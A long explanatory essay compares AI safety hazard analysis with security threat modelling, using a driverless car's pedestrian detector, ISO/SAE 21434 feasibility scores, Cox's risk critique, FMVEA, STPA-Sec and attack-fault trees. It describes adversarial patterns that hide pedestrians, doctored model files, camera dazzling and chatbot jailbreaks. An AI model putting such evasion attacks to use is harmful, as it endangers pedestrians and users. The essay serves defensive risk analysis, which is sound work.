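| Starting point | The parts of the system, and who or what can reach them | The outcomes nobody should accept |
| Causes it assumes | Mostly attackers | Malfunctions, weak designs, mistakes and foreseeable misuse |
| How it judges likelihood | By the effort an attack would take | By how often a situation or failure occurs |

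The table describes usual practice, and there are exceptions to every row. The difference over likelihood holds up best.

### What is protected, and from which side

Khlaaf's paper, dated March 2023 but not posted to a preprint server until June 2026, distinguishes threat identification from hazard analysis mainly by the direction of harm. For Khlaaf, safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security means preventing something in the surroundings, often an adversary, from harming the system. Threat modelling is a security method for finding losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, so Khlaaf considers it unsuited to measuring the harms an AI system causes. The example of the detector that misses a man in a dark coat at dusk supports this argument, because the miss fits none of STRIDE's six categories.

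In another of Khlaaf's examples, a driverless car has to get into the right lane before a turn. This is a system requirement because it describes what the car is for. The matching safety requirement forbids the car to cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, slow down or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that cuts in sharply meets the system requirement but breaks the safety requirement. Threat modellers would probably miss this because they take the intended function as given and look for ways to disturb it.

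Khlaaf also objects to borrowing tools and terms from security. Some researchers had proposed ranking AI harms with scoring schemes such as DREAD, which Khlaaf considers subjective and designed for individual vulnerabilities rather than a whole design. In security, "red teaming" means staging an attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one, but AI developers use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs, which is closer to stress testing. A customer who knows only the security meaning could trust the model too much.

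The argument is weaker for cars, where security engineers already consider harm to people outside the system. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, requires a threat analysis and risk assessment. According to *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026), the team describes damage scenarios, which are adverse consequences for road users, and rates their effects on safety, money, operation and privacy. The assessment therefore covers harm to pedestrians, but it covers the carmaker's own loss when a competitor copies the model file only if the carmaker adds a category for it, which the standard allows. The analysis would still leave out the man in the dark coat, because each threat scenario describes how an asset loses a security property.

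A single incident can also involve both harm to the system and harm by it. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024; not the team that adapted HAZOP) describes how an adversary first breaks a security property, after which the system may behave in a way that injures someone. In the patterned jacket example, the pattern fools the detector and the car may then hit the wearer.

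Qi and colleagues also show why a security failure can matter before anyone is hurt. When users trick a chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb, its guardrail has failed, even if the instructions are too crude to be dangerous, as critics often reply. The failure matters because the same kind of guardrail will have to restrain more capable models later. Similarly, a carmaker would want to repair a broken signature check on its model files even if nobody had ever sent its cars a forged file.

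### Whether a threat is a kind of hazard

According to Khlaaf, a threat can lead to a hazard or be a type of hazard. If safety is the main concern, a safety analysis can therefore often include the threat model. Engineers call this security-informed safety.

Khlaaf defines a hazard as a condition and a threat in terms of an undesirable event, so saying that a threat leads to a hazard fits these definitions better than saying that it counts as one. For example, deleting boxes from the training images is an event, and the condition it causes is a fleet of cars that do not reliably brake for people pushing bicycles. Confusing the two would probably do no harm, though, in a spreadsheet with a single column for both.

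The copied model file is a harder case. Khlaaf's definition of a hazard includes harm to assets, but only harm that the system produces, and here the competitor produces it. A safety team that took over the threat model would have to keep this entry even though it leads to no injury, and might well drop it first when short of time.

Hazard analysis can also be treated as part of threat identification. Under the broad ISO/IEC definition, low sun is a threat, so a security team could count the causes of most hazards as threats. Qi and colleagues report that some researchers treat security as part of safety and others do the reverse. The definitions do not determine which arrangement is right, so a company can choose either as long as somebody is responsible for the entries that fit only one of the two lists.

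### Starting from assets or from outcomes

The starting point affects what a team finds. A team that starts from the image store will probably notice that pictures of recognisable people could leak, which nobody would discover by working back from a collision. Working back from the collision may instead reveal that a startled driver could touch the accelerator and cancel the braking, which involves no asset. Their starting point may also explain why three threat-modelling methods found nothing about misinformation or excessive agency in the email system.

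The starting point of the analysis is a weak basis for separating threat identification from hazard analysis, because both can start from either the possible harm or the parts of the system. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the security team identifies damage scenarios together with the assets, before it considers any threat. Safety engineers who use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) start from a list of parts.

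### Dividing by intent

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes and AI security as withstanding intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. Qi and colleagues also separate the two by whether an adversary acts, but they present this as a difference in emphasis between two research communities that increasingly overlap.

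Lin and colleagues base a good argument on how computers send messages. Noise on the line can corrupt a message, so the sender adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a mismatch reveals the error. A checksum doesn't stop an adversary, who can change the message and compute a new checksum to match. To detect tampering, the sender needs a message authentication code, which nobody can compute without a secret key. The carmaker faces the same choice with its model file. A checksum will detect a faulty download, but only a signature will detect that an intruder has replaced the file on the update server.

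Qi and colleagues argue that naming both aims is useful because people tend to forget one of them. Makers of medical devices in the United States already had to manage risks to patients, but the regulator had to issue separate guidance on cybersecurity in 2014, and Congress passed a law on it in 2022. In one technical report on a language model, Qi and colleagues found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both, so governments could negotiate about "AI safety" with different ideas of what it includes.

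However, defining threats by intent is problematic. The ISO/IEC definition of a threat includes accidents, so a team that follows it will list a tired annotator as well as a malicious one. Lin and colleagues' use of intent as the boundary matches the narrow meaning of "threat" in AI security, but not the ISO/IEC definition.

Hazard analysis already covers some deliberate acts. Safety engineers have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the maker didn't intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. The driver with the phone is one example. Suppose the car also checks whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, and a driver hangs a weight on it to defeat the check. He means to get around the safeguard, but he doesn't mean to hurt anyone.

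A safety engineer would call the weight foreseeable misuse. A security engineer could list it as an attack, because Breier and Hou count a car's owner as a possible attacker, for example one who defeats a speed limiter or disables a safety monitor. Lin and colleagues assign foreseeable use to safety if it is "non-hostile". That test would put the weight under safety, but it would also put most of what owners do to their own cars there, including some things that security engineers try to prevent.

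Intent is also hard to establish. Qi and colleagues acknowledge a grey area of people who give a chatbot provocative inputs out of curiosity or for fun. Similarly, the carmaker can't tell from a missing box whether somebody deleted it or forgot to draw it.

The remaining difference is whether a cause adapts to the system and its safeguards. An attacker may look for the angle at which the detector fails and switch to a new one after the carmaker installs a better camera, but low sun does neither. The tired annotator is like the sun, and the driver with the weight is like the attacker, because if the carmaker adds a sensor to the wheel, he will look for something that fools it. For each entry on its list, a team can therefore ask whether the cause would change if the safeguard did. It can often answer without knowing anyone's motives, and the answer helps it choose between safeguards such as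 a checksum and a signature.

Some causes fall between threats and hazards. For example, drivers may watch the road less as a car's automatic braking improves. They are responding to a safeguard, but nobody is trying to defeat it.

### Average error and worst-case error

This difference in behaviour has a mathematical counterpart. Let x be a camera frame with a pedestrian in it, and let L(x) be 1 if the detector misses the pedestrian and 0 if it doesn't. Two measures of error are then:

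average error = average over x of L(x)

worst-case error = average over x of the largest L(x + δ) for any δ in S

The frames x come from ordinary driving. δ (delta) is a change an attacker makes to the scene or the frame, and S is the set of changes the attacker can make, such as any pattern that fits on a jacket. S also includes making no change, so the worst-case error can't be lower than the average error.

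Suppose the carmaker tests the detector on 1,000 frames and it misses the pedestrian in 10, an average error of 1%. Suppose also that in another 700 frames, some pattern on a jacket would have made the detector miss the pedestrian. The worst-case error is then 710 out of 1,000, or 71%, for the same detector and frames.

The 71% worst-case error means little unless S, the set of changes the attacker may make, is stated. If the attacker may cover the lens, every detector's worst-case error is 100%. The formula also picks the best pattern for each frame separately, whereas a pedestrian wears the same jacket in every frame, so 71% is not the rate at which one patterned jacket would hide its wearer. If nobody makes such jackets, the cars still miss 1% of pedestrians.

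According to Qi and colleagues, safety work usually focuses on the average case, because accident rates are fairly stable and can be estimated with enough data, apart from occasional rare events. Security work is a minimax problem, in which the developer looks for the model with the smallest worst-case loss under attack. Qi and colleagues point out that a failure that happens by chance once in a million times may happen every time if an attacker controls the conditions. Among security researchers, a single successful attack therefore largely discredits a defence.

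A team that uses only one of the measures can make poor decisions. Qi and colleagues note that some defences that a determined attacker can bypass still reduce errors from ordinary disturbances in the image. A team that looked only at attacks might discard them. Lin and colleagues warn that training a model intensively against attacks can reduce its accuracy on normal inputs. The carmaker could end up with a detector that detects people in patterned jackets, which are rare, but misses more people in plain ones.

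### Cox's case against multiplying

Once a team has a list of threats, it might estimate the risk of each with a formula that US agencies have used to protect infrastructure from terrorists:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

*Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) criticizes a formula that multiplies the probability of an attack (threat), the probability that it succeeds (vulnerability) and the resulting loss (consequence). Cox objects that the formula ignores correlations between the three factors, that analysts can't add up the risks it produces, and that it doesn't show where to spend money on defence. He also considers the numbers subjective and ambiguous, especially when they concern intelligent opponents who adapt.

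Suppose, as an invented example, that the carmaker's update server lacks a security patch on one day in ten, and that an attack succeeds only on those days. An attacker who strikes at random on one day in ten succeeds on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of days. Another attacker scans the server every morning and strikes only when the patch is missing. This attacker also strikes on one day in ten but succeeds every time, so on 10% of days. Multiplying the average threat by the average vulnerability gives 1% in both cases, because it ignores the correlation between the second attacker's strikes and the missing patch.

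One fix is to define vulnerability as the probability that an attack succeeds given that it occurs, which would be 100% for the attacker who scans. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues use this definition in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), and argue that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, for terrorism just as for natural hazards and engineered systems.

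Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that the corrected estimate depends on how the attacker decides when to strike. A patient attacker waits until success is nearly certain, so the defender can't calculate it without knowing how patient the attacker is.

A defender's estimates can become wrong because an attacker learns them. Brown and Cox imagine that experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and that the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, for which the defender is probably prepared, and the bottom two, which are unlikely to work, and chooses the third. Another attacker might trust the experts and choose whichever attack they rank first, which would make the ranking correct whatever it was. This problem does not arise with earthquakes, because ranking them does not change how likely they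 are.

Keeping the estimates secret is not enough, because the attacker may learn something the defender doesn't know. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker has the resources for only one of two attacks. Both sides put the probability of success at 30% for attack A and 60% for attack B. Either attack, if successful, would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000.

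A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B and recommends protecting heavily against B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 40% chance that it wouldn't, and the attacker would then turn to A. The expected number of lives saved is:

heavy protection against B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

light protection against both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

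The conventional analysis recommends the worse option, though the difference is less than 7%. Brown and Cox acknowledge that protecting heavily against B is right after all if the attacker's research can't reveal much.

They also claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both attacks thoroughly, because some attacks then no longer seem worth trying. That seems inconsistent with their own figures. Thorough research reduces the chance of an attempt to 72%, but every attempt then succeeds, so the attacker succeeds 72% of the time overall. An attacker who could do no research would try B and succeed only 60% of the time.

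Ezell objected in a letter that intelligence analysts already take the terrorists' knowledge into account, and that nobody had shown that methods demonstrated on toy examples would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't take into account what they don't know, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

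The general claim is right, but a counterexample does not show how often the formula misranks real targets, and Ezell's question about scale is fair to ask of any replacement. Cox favours two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses the defence with the best result. The defender therefore needs some idea of what the attacker wants, which a carmaker may not have.

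The dispute is about terrorism, but people who attack AI systems adapt too. Anthropic, for example, described MiniMax quickly switching to a new Claude model. The carmaker can take such adaptation into account without a formal model. If it encrypts the model file in the car, someone designing a patterned jacket may compute the pattern on a public detector instead. Encryption then protects against the jacket only to the extent that this pattern works less well than one computed on the car's own model.

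### Attack feasibility in ISO/SAE 21434

Carmakers rarely know how often somebody will attempt a given attack, so they rate attack feasibility, meaning how easily somebody could carry it out. The standard leaves the choice of method open and gives three examples. The most detailed adds up points for five factors, and a higher total means a harder attack.

The table lists Breier and Hou's points and applies them to a printed pattern that hides its wearer from the detector. The levels for the pattern are plausible guesses, which assume that an expert computes the pattern on a public detector within a month.

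| Factor | Possible points | Printed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 | 4 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 1 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, made to order 7, several made to order 9 | 0 |
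| Total | | 11 |

A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The printed pattern therefore rates high. If patterns from public detectors didn't work and the attacker needed the carmaker's confidential model file, the total would rise to 18, which is medium. If the work also took three months, the total would be 31, which is very low.

Published ratings change in the same way. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) gives a score of 8 to an attack that needs no confidential design data. An older kind of attack that does need such data scores 13 points higher, so it is rated low instead of high, although the damage would be the same.

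Publishing an attack can also suddenly lower the total, whereas it has no effect on how often the sun is low. If somebody posts a working pattern online, the next attacker needs only a printer and an afternoon, and the total falls from 11 to 1. If the total had started at 31, the rating would have gone from very low to high without any change to the detector. Breier and Hou describe the same effect for attacks on a car's electronics, where the first attacker may need months and a follower only the published procedure. In their analysis, one such attack can receive any of the four ratings, depending on who carries it out and what others have already published.

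The rating also depends on the method. Another of the standard's example methods is based only on the attacker's route. Attacks over a network rate high, and any that require physical access rate very low. It isn't obvious which route a jacket uses, since its wearer never touches the car. An analyst who chose "physical" would rate the jacket very low, however well the pattern worked.

Engineers disagree even about which factors matter. In *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025) regard the time an attack needs as secondary and defend a method that leaves it out. They compared this method with the five-factor one for all 256 combinations of the other four factors and got the same rating in 189. But they had calculated the time from those four factors, so the comparison couldn't show what happens when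 only the time changes, as it does after a publication. They acknowledge that all such scores rest on expert judgement and that experts will differ.

A more basic limitation is that a feasibility rating measures how easy an attack is, not how often it will happen. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) equates a low total with a higher likelihood of a successful attack, which is reasonable only if somebody wants to carry it out. None of the five factors measures motive, so the jacket rates high even though it mostly endangers the person wearing it. The exposure rating in ISO 26262 is a frequency, but it leaves out how likely the malfunction is. A security rating of "high" and an exposure rating of E4 therefore measure different things, and a team shouldn't put them in the same column.

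Cox's objection also applies to part of the standard. One of its example formulas for risk is R = 1 + I × F, where I is impact and F is feasibility. Using effort instead of a guessed probability of attack avoids having to predict the attacker's choice. But if the carmaker makes one attack harder, the formula lowers only that attack's risk, although the attacker may now switch to another.

### One missed pedestrian, two causes

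The same incident, with the same possible injury, can have different causes. For example, a pedestrian steps into the road, the detector misses him, and the system sends no braking command. Low sun may be shining into the camera, or he may be wearing a raincoat printed with a pattern that somebody designed to defeat detectors.

| | Low sun | Printed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Who would normally find it | The safety team, as a triggering condition | The security team, as evasion |
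| What the team estimates | How often cars meet a pedestrian against low sun, and how often the detector misses one | How much effort it takes to make a pattern that works |
| What evidence helps | More driving at sunrise and sunset | Attempts to build such a pattern |
| What happens after a fix | The sun stays the same | Somebody may design a new pattern |

The two causes can also produce very different totals across a fleet. All the rates in the following example are invented. The carmaker has 100,000 cars on the road, and each drives 10,000 kilometres a year, which makes a billion kilometres in total. The rates for low sun are those from the ISO 21448 example, one encounter in 100,000 kilometres and one miss in a hundred encounters:

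1,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 × 0.01 = 100 misses a year

For the pattern, suppose there is a 10% chance in any year that it ends up on a popular raincoat, whose buyers know nothing about it. The cars then encounter 1,000 wearers in their path during that year. Because every car has the same model file, the detector misses all 1,000:

0.1 × 1,000 × 1 = 100 misses a year on average

| Misses across the fleet | Low sun | Printed pattern |
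|---|---|---|
| Average per year | 100 | 100 |
| Most years | 80 to 120 | 0 |
| A bad year | About 120 | 1,000 |

The averages are equal, so a risk table based on expected values would rank the two causes together, but the yearly totals vary by very different amounts. Encounters with low sun involve different people, places and cars. If they were independent, the yearly total would nearly always be within about 20 of the average. They aren't perfectly independent, because one bright winter morning can affect a whole city, but this is unlikely to multiply the total by ten. The raincoats do multiply it by ten, because all 1,000 misses have one cause. Not every miss leads to a collision, because the driver will often brake, but a carmaker that can cope with 100 misses a year may not be able to cope with 1,000 before it finds out why they are happening.

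The carmaker also learns much more from experience about low sun than about the raincoat pattern. After one year, it knows the rate of misses in low sun to within about a fifth. After nine years without a single raincoat, it still knows very little about how likely one is, because even with a 10% chance every year, there is a 39% chance (0.9^9) that none appears in nine years.

The gap widens further if somebody can choose when the detector fails. Low sun has a 0.01^3, or one in a million, chance of making the detector miss three separate pedestrians in a row, but somebody with three of the raincoats can produce the same result in an afternoon.

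The effect of a repair also differs. If a better camera halves the misses in low sun, the total falls to 50 a year and stays there. If the carmaker retrains the detector to recognise people in the raincoat, the misses stop until somebody computes a new pattern, which takes an expert up to a month on the assumptions behind the total of 11 points.

The boundary between the two causes is not fixed. Someone standing beside a crossing can use a mirror to reflect sunlight into the camera of an approaching car. The effect on the image is much like that of low sun, but it no longer depends on the time of day, and the rate of one encounter in 100,000 kilometres doesn't apply to that crossing. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) mentions sunbeams among the ordinary influences on a vehicle's camera and lists strong light aimed at the camera as an attack.

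Kühr and colleagues reviewed 42 papers on attacks and 35 on ordinary disturbances, and found that the two groups of researchers often worked in parallel with little awareness of each other. They also tested high dynamic range imaging, which captures very bright and very dark areas in the same picture, and found that it reduced the effect of blinding attacks. A carmaker that buys such a camera because of low sun may also get some protection against the mirror. It shouldn't expect the same protection against the raincoat, because a better camera also gives the detector a clearer picture of the pattern.

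## How the two analyses are carried out together

A camera chosen to cope with low sun may also help against an attacker with a mirror, but a carmaker will learn this only if its safety and security teams talk to each other. Attacks on control systems can injure people directly. *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues, 2017) mentions a cyberattack in Łódź that derailed four trams and injured 12 people. A security team looking only for stolen data would have missed this possibility, as would a safety team looking only for broken parts.

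A company can join the two analyses by adding attacks to the safety team's tables, by doing a single analysis for both purposes, or by keeping two analyses and exchanging the results.

### Attacks in the safety team's tables

SAHARA, short for security-aware hazard analysis and risk assessment, adds STRIDE to the hazard analysis in ISO 26262. Macher, Sporer and colleagues developed it for cars in *SAHARA* (2015). The analysts first rate the hazards and write the safety goals as usual. They then use STRIDE to list attacks, and rate the resources and know-how each attack requires and how critical its consequences would be. These three ratings determine a security level. According to Chockalingam and colleagues, threats with a criticality above 2 may violate a safety goal and go on to further safety analysis.

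For the braking function, this filter should pass on the replaced model file and hold back the copied one, because the theft costs the carmaker money but does not itself injure anyone. That keeps the safety team's table short. However, a thief can use the copy to design a patterned jacket for an attack that does endanger people. An analyst who rates the theft by itself would filter out the first step of that attack.

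Failure modes, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA) puts failures and attacks in one table. *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, by Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues, derives FMVEA by finding a security counterpart for each part of an ordinary FMEA. Its example is an engine test stand whose measuring devices receive their settings from a local control panel.

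| FMEA | FMVEA | Example from the test stand |
|---|---|---|
| Failure cause | Vulnerability, and a threat agent who exploits it | The panel does not verify devices, and an insider has access to the cable |
| Failure mode | Threat mode, taken from STRIDE | The insider's equipment poses as a measuring device |
| Failure effect | Threat effect | New settings never reach the real device |
| Failure probability | Attack probability | A score of 8 |

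The stand can tilt an engine to test its lubrication in curves. If one device keeps its old settings while the others change, the conflicting commands could destroy both the engine and the stand, so Schmittner and colleagues rate an attack that causes this as catastrophic. A security analyst working alone might have recorded a spoofed device without considering the effect on the engine.

The attack probability is a sum of four ratings, each from 1 to 3:

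attack probability = motivation + capabilities + reachability + unusualness

Standard components score 3 for unusualness, despite the name, because more attackers know how they work. The insider scores 3 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 8. All the totals in the published example are between 7 and 9, on a scale from 4 to 12, so they do little to distinguish the attacks. The severity ratings for the same attacks range from insignificant to catastrophic.

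A system scores 3 for reachability if it is on a public network and 1 if it is on no network. This would mislead a carmaker, because a camera that an attacker can influence only with light would score 1 even though anyone on the pavement can reach it.

Schmittner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has calibrated the totals against failure probabilities. A carmaker can enter an 8 for an attack and one failure in 100,000 hours for a sensor in the same table, but cannot tell which is more likely. To measure real frequencies, researchers can set up decoy systems and count the attacks on them. In one experiment, three decoys attracted 39 attacks in 28 days. Schmittner and colleagues advise against using these figures in calculations. Decoys on the internet also provide no data on people with patterned jackets.

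FMVEA also inherits FMEA's limitation of considering one cause at a time, and Schmittner and colleagues concede that it can overlook attacks with several stages. In one row of the example, an attacker intercepts login details. They rate this as insignificant because it causes no immediate danger, though they note that the attacker could use the details for further attacks.

The idea is still in development. *An Integrated Failure and Threat Mode and Effect Analysis (FTMEA) Framework* (Armato, Khatun and Fischer, 2026) applies it to the chips in cars and adds numerical factors for the correlation between failures and threats.

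### One analysis that starts from losses

*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) proposed STPA-Sec, which extends STPA to security. Young and Leveson want analysts to examine the structure that let the system become vulnerable, rather than treat threats as the immediate cause of losses. Much as in STPA, the analysts list unacceptable losses, draw the control loops and look for unsafe commands. They consider attackers only at the end, as one more reason why an unsafe command might occur.

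The reasons for this order are partly practical. A company can make a short list of the losses it wants to prevent, but it can't list everyone who might attack it. It also controls its own design but has hardly any control over attackers.

One change to the design can also deal with several causes. Low sun, a patterned raincoat and a doctored model file all leave the braking software with a process model that shows an empty road. If the carmaker adds a radar and has the software brake when the radar detects a person, that may help in all three cases, and even against an attack on the camera that nobody has thought of yet.

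*Exploring the Modeling of Attack Strategies for STPA* (Altawairqi and Maarek, 2019) objects that STPA-Sec leaves out too much about the attacker. STPA-Sec replaces hazards with vulnerabilities but otherwise follows the same process as STPA, and it does not distinguish deliberate scenarios from accidental ones. The analyst has no set place to record what an attacker wants or can do. This matters in the radar example because the raincoat's designer may respond to the radar by looking for a material that hides people from it.

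The remedy is to add an attack-defence tree, a diagram of an attacker's options and the safeguards against each. The top of the tree contains only the attacker's aims. Below each aim, the analyst considers how an attacker with that aim could tamper with each element of the control loop. The bottom of the tree contains the concrete weaknesses that would make this tampering possible.

The worked example is based on an attack reported in 2014, in which intruders used a phishing email to get into a German steel mill and made it impossible to shut down the blast furnace properly. Here, an attacker's aim might be to overheat the furnace, one method would be to falsify its temperature reading, and one weakness would be an employee who opens the email. The example is rough in places. One safety constraint forbids the computer to open a water valve in the same situation where the analysis lists failing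 to open it as unsafe.

*Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (2016) reports several other limitations of STPA-Sec, found in an analysis of a hybrid car's battery system. According to *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, the method does not consider security problems that have no effect on safety, such as a loss of confidentiality. For example, a car's footage of a woman leaving a clinic can leak without causing any unsafe command to the brakes.

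Young and Leveson's argument about where to start withstands these objections, but a team does have to return to analysing the attackers after it has found the unsafe commands, and it needs another method for that part. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019) similarly finds the top-down approach most useful while engineers are still working out the concept of a system, but insufficient by itself.

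### Two analyses that exchange results

Carmakers have separate standards for safety and security, so they often do separate analyses. ISO 26262 requires them to keep the people responsible for functional safety (safety that depends on electronics working correctly) in communication with those responsible for cybersecurity. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard, has a similar requirement.

For the braking function, the safety team could first send the security team its two hazardous events, failure to brake and needless braking. The security team would treat each as a damage scenario, look for attacks that could cause it, and rate their feasibility. It would then send back a list of the attacks and its proposed safeguards. The safety team has to check whether those safeguards create new hazards. For example, if decrypting each camera frame delays braking by a tenth of a second, a car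 at 50 km/h travels another 1.4 metres before it starts to brake.

The teams can share the severity rating, because a collision does the same damage whatever its cause, but they should not share the exposure rating. An event that requires a very rare driving situation gets a low level under ISO 26262, but an attacker may be able to wait for that situation or create it. Controllability can change as well, since an attacker may choose a bend where the driver has no time to react.

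Software can do part of the exchange. *Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis using a Model-Based Methodology* (2022) describes a method that derives the security analysis from the results of a safety analysis, following an approach that Bosch engineers proposed in 2019. This saves work and ensures that every known hazard reaches the security team. But a list derived from hazards won't include the copied model file, so the security team still has to examine its own assets.

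The safety and security teams need to keep exchanging information after the start of a project. Schmittner and colleagues point out that security measures have a much shorter useful life than safety measures, because attackers' methods improve. For example, the safety team may have left patterned clothing out of its argument because the security team rated the attack as very difficult. If a published pattern later changes that rating, the security team has to tell the safety team.

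### A tree with faults and attacks

A fault tree shows how small failures combine to cause a large one. Engineers put the outcome they want to prevent at the top and connect the causes below it with AND and OR gates. An attack tree does the same for attacks, and an attack-fault tree combines the two. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, date fault trees to the early 1960s and attack trees to the 1990s.

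In a small tree for the pedestrian detector, the top event is that the car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path:

no braking = fault branch OR attack branch

fault branch = dead camera OR (low sun AND a miss because of it)

attack branch = (pattern AND raincoat) OR (update server AND signing key)

In the attack branch, an attacker either designs a pattern and prints it on the pedestrian's raincoat, or breaks into the update server and steals the signing key so that the cars accept a doctored model file. The figures in this example are invented. The camera is not working in one of every 10,000 encounters with a pedestrian. The sun is low in 2% of encounters, and in those the network misses 1% of pedestrians. Designing the pattern costs the attacker €5,000, the printed raincoat €100, breaking into the server €50,000 and stealing the key €200,000.

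For independent faults, an AND gate multiplies the probabilities, and an OR gate gives the chance that at least one of the events happens:

low sun and a miss = 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002

fault branch = 1 − (1 − 0.0001) × (1 − 0.0002) ≈ 0.0003

For attacks, an AND gate adds the costs, because the attacker has to pay for every step. An OR gate takes the lowest cost, because the attacker can choose:

attack branch = the lower of 5,000 + 100 and 50,000 + 200,000 = €5,100

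The carmaker can't add 0.0003 to €5,100, since one is a probability and the other an amount of money. To convert the €5,100 into a probability, it would need to know the chance, q, that somebody carries out the attack in a given encounter. The total would then be:

no braking = 1 − (1 − 0.0003) × (1 − q)

If q is one in a million, the total is still about 0.0003. If q is one in a hundred, the total is about 0.0103, or 34 times as high. The value of q depends on how many people want to do this and how badly they want to, and it can't be determined from the tree.

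Even when attacks are rated by probability, OR gates still work differently for faults and attacks. Kolb and colleagues explain that an OR gate in a fault tree gives the total probability, whereas in an attack tree it takes the highest probability among the options. Two independent faults with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance that at least one occurs. An attacker who has to choose between two attacks, each with a 10% chance of success, still has a 10% chance. Software that applies one rule to the whole tree will miscalculate either the fault branches or the attack branches.

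An analyst can instead keep both numbers. In one of the methods Chockalingam and colleagues reviewed, the team finds the minimal cut sets, the smallest groups of events that are enough to cause the top event. A group of faults gets a probability, a group of attacks gets a rating, and a mixed group gets both.

Suppose there is also a cheap pattern that works only in low sun. It forms a mixed group with a probability of 0.02 and a cost of €100, including the raincoat. The danger depends on what the attacker knows before acting. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) shows this with a system of two components. Each component has a 50% chance of a random fault, and it stops only if it has the fault and somebody attacks it, which costs 10. The system shuts down if either component stops.

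An attacker who must act without seeing the faults can get a 50% chance of success at a cost of 10, or 75% at a cost of 20. An attacker who can see the faults first attacks only a component that already has one, and gets the same 75% chance for at most 10. The average cost is only 7.5, because a quarter of the time neither component has a fault and the attacker spends nothing. The maximum matters to an attacker with a fixed budget for one attempt, and the average to one who attacks many similar systems, such as a fleet of cars.

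The same reasoning applies to the cheap pattern, if both patterns always work under the conditions they need.

| What the attacker does | Cost | Chance that the car does not brake |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €0 | 0.03% |
| Uses the cheap pattern at a time fixed in advance | €100 | 2% |
| Waits for low sun and then uses the cheap pattern | €100 | 100% |
| Uses the expensive pattern at any time | €5,100 | 100% |

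An attacker who can wait has no reason to use an attack pattern that takes more resources. Kolb and colleagues report that the developers of one kind of tree claim an attack is very unlikely to cause a disruption if it also requires several improbable events. This is true only if the attacker can neither wait for those events nor cause them.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg presents the result as a Pareto front, a list of the attacker's options that leaves out any option worse than another on both cost and probability. If an attack works only some of the time, the analyst can put a chance event next to it under an AND gate. Larger trees need software, because even the two-component system allows 256 strategies for an attacker who can see the faults. A Pareto front does not determine how much the carmaker should spend on each branch, but it shows what a safeguard would change. For instance, encrypting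 the model file in the car has no effect on this front, because both patterns come from public detectors.

### Safeguards that work against each other

Safety and security measures can affect each other in four ways, according to a classification that Kolb and colleagues take from an earlier survey.

| Relationship | Example from the braking function |
|---|---|
| One depends on the other | Tests of the detector are valid for a car only if the car runs the tested file, which the signature check ensures |
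| Each strengthens the other | A radar helps both in low sun and against a printed pattern |
| They conflict | A rule that stops the car on doubtful input lets an attacker stop it |
| They are independent | Encrypting the stored street images protects privacy and has no effect on braking |

The standard example of a conflict is a locked door, which keeps burglars out but traps people in a fire. A lock that opens when the fire alarm sounds lets people escape, but a burglar can open the door by setting off the alarm.

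A braking function can have the same kind of flaw. Suppose the carmaker adds a rule that stops the car whenever the picture is too poor to rule out a pedestrian. In low sun, the share of pedestrians for whom the network causes a missed stop falls from 1% to 0.1%, so the fault branch falls from 0.0003 to 0.00012. But anyone with a bright lamp can now make the car brake in front of a lorry by dazzling the camera. Needless braking was rated level D under ISO 26262 and failure to brake only level B, so the rule reduces the less strictly rated failure but makes the more strictly rated one easier to cause.

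SMIRK follows the opposite rule and does not brake for unfamiliar images. An attacker who can make the system uncertain can trigger whichever response the designers chose for those cases.

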